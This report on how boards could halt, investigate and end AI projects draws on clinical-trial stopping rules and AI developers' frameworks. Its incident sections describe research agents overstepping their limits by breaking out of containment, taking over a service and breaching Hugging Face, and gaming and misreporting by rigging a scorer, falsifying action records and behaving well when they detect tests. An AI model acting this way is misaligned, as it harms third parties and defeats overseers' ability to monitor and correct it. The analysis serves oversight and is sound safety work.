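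The committee can only recommend that the trial continue, change, suspend recruitment or end. The sponsor, or a steering committee that runs the trial, makes the decision. But a sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths would have to explain itself to the regulator whose approval it needs to sell the drug.

A committee that checks the results repeatedly is more likely to be misled by chance. By convention, researchers call a difference between two groups significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969) that the false-alarm rate rises from 5% for a single look to about 14% for five evenly spaced looks at the same significance level. This is lower than the 23% rate for five separate trials because each look includes the data from earlier ones.

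Statisticians deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. They measure the evidence by *z*, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (roughly the size of difference that chance tends to produce). With a single look, the 5% level requires a *z* of 1.96. The table gives three widely used sets of limits for five looks, named after the statisticians who proposed them. The figure in brackets is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large at that look.

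| Look | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 (0.000005) | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 2 | 3.23 (0.0013) | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 3 | 2.63 (0.008) | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 4 | 2.28 (0.023) | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 5 | 2.04 (0.041) | 2.41 (0.016) | 1.96 (0.05) |

The O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock limits keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, and the Haybittle-Peto limits raise it very slightly. Pocock's limits make it easiest to stop early but set a stricter threshold at the final analysis. A final *z* of 2.2 would be significant under the other two methods but not under Pocock's. The O'Brien-Fleming limits make it almost impossible to stop at the first look, when there are few patients and chance differences are common.

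These limits require equally strong evidence of benefit and harm, but many committees will stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm. It would be wrong to keep giving patients a drug that seems to be killing them just to gather stronger evidence.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the United States in 1987, tested drugs that doctors already prescribed widely. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. In April 1989, the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping both drugs.

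Echt and colleagues published the full results in 1991, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). A simple calculation from these totals gives a *z* of about 4.0, which exceeds every limit in the table except O'Brien-Fleming's for a first look. The board, however, used its own limits.

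The trial enrolled only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed, so the drugs had worked as designed. A committee that tracked heartbeats instead of deaths would have judged them a success.

The board had stopped the testing of two drugs, but the trial continued to test the idea behind them with a third, moricizine, until 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial too.

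### The Seoul commitments and OpenAI's Critical threshold

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risks below those thresholds.

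This is the closest the leading developers have come to jointly promising in advance to end a project. It is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. It also has no time limit, so a company can keep trying new safeguards for years without admitting that none of them will work.

Developers mostly tied the resulting rules to capability thresholds, so the rules apply based on what a model can do, whether or not it has done any harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a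 Critical standard.

That rule only suspends work, because the halt ends once OpenAI has a suitable standard. The framework mentions a Critical standard but doesn't describe it, so nobody outside the company can work out how long a halt would last.

Under the framework, if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, it must check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Heron's theft of passwords would therefore lead to a review. It would lead to a halt only if it also showed that Heron was at the Critical level.

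Tests of Astra brought the Critical rule into play at OpenAI in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Different models had caused the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes OpenAI as stating that Astra had no part in it.

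Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused only the activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. This was more cautious than the rule's wording in that OpenAI acted on a possibility, before it had reached a finding. But the partial pause was less drastic than the halt to development described in the rule.

On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers with the safeguards described in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was working on its standard while it already had a valuable model to release, which is when the pressure to accept a lenient standard is greatest, though it may well have had an adequate one by the time the release began.

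OpenAI had expected to do this work earlier. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026, is a companion document about complying with new laws in California and the European Union. It leaves the older framework as the foundation.

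OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also announced an exception to the framework's requirements. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

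The exception would affect a halt indirectly, since OpenAI could meet a lower Critical standard sooner. The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more careless, because once anyone can obtain one dangerous model, a second adds less to the total danger. Staying more careful than the rival also constrains OpenAI little if the rival has almost no safeguards. The requirement to announce the change is more useful, because people outside OpenAI could see that it had relaxed its rule and challenge the reasons.

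### Anthropic's pause pledge and its removal

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as stating that its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

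The company removed the pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. One reason, according to Anthropic (2026), was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

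Anthropic also argued that some of the safeguards it might need were more than any single company could put in place. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from government security agencies. Governments had also been slower to act on AI safety than Anthropic had hoped.

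The argument that attracted the most attention was about competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. The same passage says this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor reports that a member of Anthropic's board wrote in favour of more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them.

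Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still contains some promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

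Both promises apply when Anthropic would lose relatively little by delaying, because no competitor is close behind or its competitors are also careful. In a close race against a careless rival, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers create, its board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

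In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for AI that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, according to a 10 November amendment to its prospectus quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

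Crossing the threshold did not automatically stop anything. Amodei said the pause in releases that Anthropic announced at the end of the month was voluntary. A developer can evidently pause without a rule that forces it to, but outsiders could not have predicted this pause because no published rule required it.

### What carries over from clinical trials

A review board could copy much of a data monitoring committee's procedure. It could write down its criteria before the first test, plan the number of tests, and have someone outside the project prepare the results. It could also keep those results from the managers until it had reached a view, although engineers need to see some of them to repair faults.

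The statistics of repeated looks also apply to AI safety tests, though the greater danger for a developer may be a false pass. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the developer makes small changes that don't fix the fault and tests the model five times, the chance of at least one pass is 41%. A board should therefore ask how many times a model failed before it passed.

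However, an AI incident usually lacks the comparison group that a trial has. The board could see that 63 deaths among patients recovering from heart attacks were a disaster only because few had died in the placebo group; without that comparison, the number might not have seemed unusual. Engineers can run copies of a model under different safeguards and compare how the copies behave, but they can't observe what would have happened if the developer had never built the model.

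Trials also count a harm that is easy to define. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent severe harms, which kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No board could wait for several of those before drawing a conclusion, so it has to count earlier signs, such as escapes from a test environment or attempts to switch off monitoring. The heart drugs show why relying on such signs is risky. Training could make escapes rarer while leaving the model just as likely to cause harm in other ways.

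The biggest difference is who decides whether to stop. In clinical trials, the limits are guidelines, and a data monitoring committee may continue past one if other evidence suggests that the result is a fluke, or stop before reaching one. People can trust the committee with that discretion because its members lose nothing if the drug fails. An AI developer's executives, and many of the directors above them, work for the business whose product is in question. A developer that judges itself therefore has a weaker claim to the same discretion, so the example of clinical trials supports stricter rules for AI developers than trials use.

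In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. They found that government agencies in those sectors commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and companies must prove that they stay within that limit. American nuclear operators, for example, must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. In AI, they found loosely defined conditions that may lead to loosely defined actions, with no mandatory and continuous outside check. The study predates the European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but its description remains largely accurate for models still in development.

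Nuclear regulators can set numerical limits on risk because engineers have decades of data on how reactors fail. British regulators rely less on numbers than American ones. They require each operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and to defend its choices in a safety case. The British approach may suit AI better while nobody can calculate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe.

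### Binding rules and flexible ones

Anthropic's experience shows how a rule written early can be wrong. Its 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and made it a signal for further testing instead. In 2026 it revised its definition of automated AI research twice in about three months and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A company bound to the original wording could have stopped harmless work or missed something dangerous.

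A strict consequence can also distort the measurement. If crossing a threshold automatically halts a project worth billions of dollars, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model is just below it, or to write the next threshold so that no model crosses it. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined its future safeguards to make compliance easy, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose. A milder consequence may make it easier for staff to report honestly that a model has crossed the threshold.

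A stopping rule can influence the managers whose project it might end, but it doesn't restrain other companies. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI complains that it paused training in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. It proposes shared capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. These would give the industry a number to agree on, but perplexity measures a model's ability and reveals little about how the model will use it.

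The best evidence for binding rules also comes from Anthropic. In the same account of why it was dropping the pledge, the company said its policy had worked as a "forcing function". It reported that staff treated safeguards as requirements for launching models, which led it to develop better methods of blocking dangerous requests and put them into use in May 2025. Managers in the Heron example pay for protection for the same reason, because they believe their project depends on it. However, this is Anthropic's own assessment. The safeguards were also affordable, so the evidence doesn't show that the rule would have worked if they had cost far more.

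People outside a company also rely on its rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But thezvi argues that others had acted on those promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements between developers harder. In a second post, thezvi describes the new policy as a plan of action that depends on trust, because the company can change it at any time.

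Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some tightened it, for instance by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews, but the removal of the pause pledge was much more important. The board must approve each change after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so a weaker rule could come into force the same day it becomes public.

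Kydland and Prescott suggested that governments let new economic rules take effect only after a two-year delay, and this remedy would also work here. An AI developer can't wait that long to correct every mistake, but it could tighten its rules immediately and delay any change that weakens them. Nobody could then relax a rule to rescue a project that had just broken it. Legislation would bind a company more firmly. Amodei now proposes a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves and would apply to Anthropic and its competitors.

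Delay alone would not turn a suspension into a termination. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules set conditions for resuming work, and neither sets a date after which the company must give up. A board that wanted a rule capable of ending Heron could adopt something like this:

1. If Heron or any copy of it gains access to a system outside its test environment, all runs with tools stop the same day.
2. An assessor whom the project's managers did not choose establishes within two weeks whether this happened.
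3. Work resumes only if the board approves a written plan to fix the cause.
4. If the board has approved no plan after 90 days, the company deletes the weights and closes the project.
5. Any change that weakens this rule takes effect after a year and does not apply to models already in training.

The board would still decide whether a repair is likely to work, which is where its judgement is most useful, but it could not wait indefinitely. The 90-day figure is arbitrary, and the rule would sometimes end a project that another month of work could have saved.

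## Halting the work and finding out whether the fault can be fixed

The rule suggested for Heron would let work resume only if the board approved a plan to fix the cause of the escape. The board can't judge the plan without knowing the cause. To find the cause, someone has to stop the work in time, keep the evidence and investigate. OpenAI had to do all of this in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it has published enough about its decisions to show which ones went wrong.

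### Stopping before anyone knows what happened

In August 2026, OpenAI described a new rule for stopping work. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine what the model did with its tools and any reasoning it wrote down. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

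This rule moves the burden of proof to the engineer who wants to keep a run going, who has to show that nothing is wrong. Otherwise, an engineer who wanted to stop the run would have to persuade colleagues that it is dangerous. People can rarely prove either in the first hour of an incident, so under the rule the run stops while they are unsure, rather than continuing.

The rule will sometimes halt harmless work, but restarting a run from a saved copy is usually a minor setback compared with a break-in. The greater danger is that staff who see frequent false alarms will learn to dismiss alerts quickly. A review board could guard against this by having someone outside the project recheck a sample of the alerts that staff called false.

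An incident can also last well over 30 minutes before anyone stops it. OpenAI allows a separate 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring detects the activity, and the monitoring may detect it late or miss it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) does not always reveal its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

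The rule covers all use of Astra with tools. It also covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models. It still depends on a person answering the page, but OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds.

### The decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran many copies of them as agents, which work on tasks with software tools. It meant to keep most of the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on OpenAI's network, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not yet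 understand what these events meant for containment.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit security flaws, and discovered that the agents were using a message board. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, which may have made an attack on the wrong target look less alarming. But the staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have called the alert false. If the August rule had been in force and the alert had received the highest priority, they would have had to pause.

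The evaluation continued until 4 July, when the agents' activity crashed the shared software service that held the message board. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI then rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

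The restart was a worse mistake than the June decision, because by then staff knew that agents had taken over part of the company's own network. Staff repaired the flaw without finding out why the agents had looked for one. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet. They exploited more software flaws and used login details that people had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

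Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, after another internal alert, OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It disclosed this publicly a day later (OpenAI, 2026).

Not For Private Gain argues that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable, and points out that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the incident closely, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar incident.

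One team saw the message board in May, and on-call staff saw it again in June, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it. If one person had received all three reports, the restart would have been much harder to justify. OpenAI now plans a protocol that specifies who must be told about such behaviour, who can pause or terminate the affected activity, and who approves restarting it.

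### Preserving the evidence

Rebuilding the service in July cleared the message board. OpenAI had saved the service's storage first, so the messages may have survived, but the leaders in charge didn't know the board existed and had no reason to look for it. The restart went ahead without the best available evidence of what the agents had been doing.

After an incident, a board should expect the developer to keep:

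- saved copies of the model from before, during and after the training run, which can show when the behaviour began
- the training tasks, the scoring software and a record of what earned high scores
- the instructions and settings for the run, including how long the model could work
- complete records of the agents' actions and written reasoning
- network logs, stored where neither the agents nor the project's managers can alter them
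- a record of who received each warning and what they decided.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's technical report omitted the specific prompt researchers had given the agents.

Investigators also can't assume that an agent hasn't altered the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that more than 7% of the agent transcripts it examined contained falsified records of actions. The ones METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more skilful ones might have escaped notice. OpenAI made METR's copy of the message board on 20 July, the day after agents gained control of the system that held the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs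 weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

The model itself is evidence, but securing it can make it hard to study. OpenAI encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and restricted access to it, so METR could not run it, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. This protected outsiders from another escape, but nobody could test how the model would behave with a different task or different instructions. A board could instead have one copy kept on isolated computers, where only investigators may run it. If the board ordered every copy deleted on the first day, it might never learn whether a successor would have the same fault.

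### Who should investigate

The developer's staff have to do much of the investigation, because they know the training software and can begin at once. But they may prefer an explanation that lets their project continue, and some of them may have made the decisions under review. An outside investigator can check their account.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked for a broader set and reviewed about 1,300. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

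The review gave a more precise account of the agents' motives than OpenAI's technical report, which describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had learned to generate the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. A developer that blamed the incident on stolen answers might protect its answers better without addressing that motive.

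However, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how to correct it and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work, all of which a board needs to know when choosing between redesign and termination. OpenAI also limited the reviewers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. It could remove non-public information from the published review, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

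METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. METR also admits that, while editing the review, it was aware that the review might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future.

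A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms. The reader wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB can subpoena evidence. It lets manufacturers and airlines help gather facts, since they know the equipment, but excludes them from the analysis and writes the report itself. It cannot ground an aircraft, so its investigators don't have to defend a decision about whether the aircraft should fly.

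The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to describe what happened and also look for the origins of misbehaviour in reinforcement learning. To do this properly, investigators would need to run the model and study its training data. A review board could make that access a condition of resuming work, and could require that the findings reach it before the project's managers can edit them.

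Investigators should also return to check the repairs. METR and Redwood published a pilot review in October 2026, after finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, so that the 30 minutes for deciding whether to pause would never have begun. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

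### Repairable and inherent faults

A fault is repairable if the developer can remove it and still have a useful system. It is inherent if it comes from whatever makes the system useful, so that removing one removes the other. A board has good reason to think a fault repairable if investigators can establish four things:

1. They know the cause. Ideally, they can make the behaviour appear by introducing the cause and disappear by taking it away.
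2. The fix acts on that cause, and does more than block the route the model happened to take.
3. The behaviour does not return when they change the conditions, for instance by giving the model new tasks, different tools or more time.
4. The behaviour is not a product of the system's useful abilities. The fixed model should still do its job about as well as before.

OpenAI's long-running model, which it withdrew from employees and later restored, had a fault that looks repairable. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long jobs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model followed its instructions for longer. The fix addressed a plausible cause and made the model more useful. OpenAI also built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use.

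The repairs to OpenAI's network in early July do not meet the second and third conditions. They closed one route, and the agents soon found another. The later investigation went much deeper and identified four patterns behind the behaviour: gaming the scoring system, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to access, and that this probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the main research model.

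Engineers can in principle fix rewards for bad behaviour by changing the scoring. Persistence is harder to deal with. OpenAI deliberately trained the research model to persist and collaborate because people want agents that can finish long, difficult jobs. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication came from training agents to work together. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason. These findings suggest that the misconduct came partly from qualities OpenAI wanted.

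There is also evidence that a model's persistence can be separated from its tendency to break into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's commercial products. If the model was still working hard on its tasks, persistence need not lead to break-ins, so a board would want to know whether it solved as many of them. The board should also ask whether this setup only suppressed the tendency, since a message from another agent might be enough to override the instructions.

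OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks, or reward agents for admitting that they cannot finish. Either would help, but customers will also give agents impossible jobs without realising it. The third condition therefore requires testing agents on new impossible tasks to see whether they have learned to stop.

### What a safety case adds

A developer can be satisfied with each repair and still be wrong about whether the whole system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to state its claims, connect each one to evidence, and admit its assumptions. A board could ask for the same kind of argument before a training run resumes.

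Suppose Heron's managers want to resume its training. Their safety case might rest on these claims:

| Claim | Evidence the board could ask for | Finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Heron took passwords because the scoring rewarded any finished job | Copies trained with the old scoring steal, and copies trained with new scoring do not | Both sets of copies steal |
| The new scoring has removed the behaviour | Many clean runs on unfamiliar tasks | Heron behaves well only when it recognises a test |
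| Heron could not get out if it tried again | An independent team tries to break the containment and fails | A shared service still connects to the internet |
| Staff would stop an escape in time | Unannounced drills, including at night | Heron can act without the monitors noticing |

The last two claims don't depend on the repair having worked, so if the evidence for them is strong, the board can accept some doubt about the second claim. A safety case also applies only to its stated context, so the managers would need a new one if they later gave Heron access to the internet.

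A safety case for OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have needed an argument that agents could no longer reach the internet or coordinate with one another. The available evidence showed only that OpenAI had removed some credentials and blocked a known flaw. Someone writing the argument might have noticed that this evidence was not enough and asked the team that saw the message board in May.

But people can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record of service was safe anyway. A review board should therefore pay someone independent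 to look for flaws in a safety case before deciding whether to accept it.

### How much a clean record proves

Much of the evidence in the Heron case would come from running the model many times and counting escapes, which is less informative when escapes are rare.

A single escape shows that Heron can escape, but it gives little idea of how often. Suppose Heron escaped once in 1,000 runs. The obvious estimate of its escape rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, or from one escape in 40,000 runs to one in 180.

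Engineers then change the scoring and run Heron another 1,000 times without an escape. If the true escape rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 runs the limit is about 0.3%, three times the original estimate, so the fix could have made Heron worse even though no escape occurred in these runs.

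If the fix did nothing and the rate is still 0.1%, Heron would produce 1,000 clean runs 37% of the time. Suppose the board thought beforehand that the fix was equally likely to have worked completely or not at all. By Bayes' rule, the clean runs raise the probability that it worked to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37), or about 73%. If the board had started with a probability of 20%, perhaps because an earlier repair had failed, the same runs would raise it to only about 40%.

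More runs help, as the table shows.

| Clean runs after the fix | Upper limit on the escape rate | Chance of this record if the rate is still 0.1% | Probability that the fix worked, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% | 73% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost zero | Over 99.9% |

The last column is too optimistic if a fix can partly work. A fix that cut the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would produce 10,000 clean runs 37% of the time, and Heron would still be able to escape. The developer needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

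Even an escape rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. At that rate, a developer that launched 30,000 agents should expect three escapes.

Investigators can learn more from fewer runs by recreating conditions in which the old model often misbehaved. If the old Heron escaped in 10% of runs when it faced an impossible task and had plenty of time, 30 clean runs under those conditions would be as strong evidence that the fix had some effect as 3,000 clean ordinary runs. The targeted runs would reveal less about whether Heron might escape for some other reason, so the board needs both kinds of test.

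### When the runs are misleading

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, meaning that what happens in one does not affect another. OpenAI's agents were not independent. About 1,200 of them shared a message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did, so counting 700 separate failures would exaggerate the evidence. Similarly, 1,000 clean runs might all be clean because no agent happened to make the first discovery.

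Runs can also resemble one another without any communication between them. Suppose the 1,000 clean runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. A common way to approximate the equivalent number of independent runs is to divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts at each task and *ρ* measures how alike those attempts are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 1,000 runs count as about 180 independent ones, and the upper limit on the escape rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%. If attempts at the same task always turn out the same way, the 1,000 runs count as only 100, and the limit is 3%.

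The runs must also resemble the work the model will do. After the July incident, a developer could have produced a clean record by testing agents on easy tasks with little time to reason. A board should ask how many of the runs involved hard or impossible tasks, how long the agents worked, and whether they had the tools and instructions they would have after the restart.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's agents often reasoned about how ExploitGym would grade them, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Some read the test's published description and concluded that having the right answer was not enough, because the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Here, thinking about the test made the agents behave worse. A model that expected a test to punish escapes could use similar reasoning to behave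 well until the test was over.

An earlier experiment is more directly relevant to repairs. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness caused part of the improvement. Although o3 is a much older model and the training probably did some good, the result shows that a fix can look more effective in tests than it is.

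If Heron recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those, 1,000 clean runs provide only 500 useful ones, and the upper limit doubles to 0.6%. If it recognises all of them, running more tests adds no useful evidence. Investigators can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real jobs, and by checking whether the model behaves differently when it is more obvious that it is being tested. The most realistic evidence comes from letting the model do real work under close monitoring, but then people outside the company bear the risk that the fix has failed.

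## Choosing between continuing, redesigning and terminating

Even a thorough investigation usually leaves a review board unsure whether the fault is inherent. The board must then decide how likely an inherent fault must be to justify a redesign, and how much more likely it must be to justify ending the project. The answer depends on how serious each possible mistake would be, how good the tests are and whether managers will act on the results.

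### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Egret, the imaginary successor to Heron, has escaped from its test environment. If Egret is sound, meaning ordinary repairs will fix the fault, finishing it is worth 10. If the fault is inherent, finishing Egret will lose 500. The unit could be $10 million or $100 million, since only the ratios affect the choice. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is inherent.

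Termination is worth 0, because it gives up the gain of 10 and avoids the loss of 500. The money already spent on Egret doesn't count, since no decision can recover it.

If the board lets Egret continue unchanged, the expected value is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 500*p*, or 10 − 510*p*.

The board can also order a redesign followed by tests, at a total cost of 2. The tests catch an inherent fault 80% of the time and fail a sound project 10% of the time, and the board ends any project that fails them. A sound Egret then has a 90% chance of going ahead, for an average gain of 9. An Egret with an inherent fault has a 20% chance, for an average loss of 100. Redesign is therefore worth 9 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p* − 2, or 7 − 109*p*.

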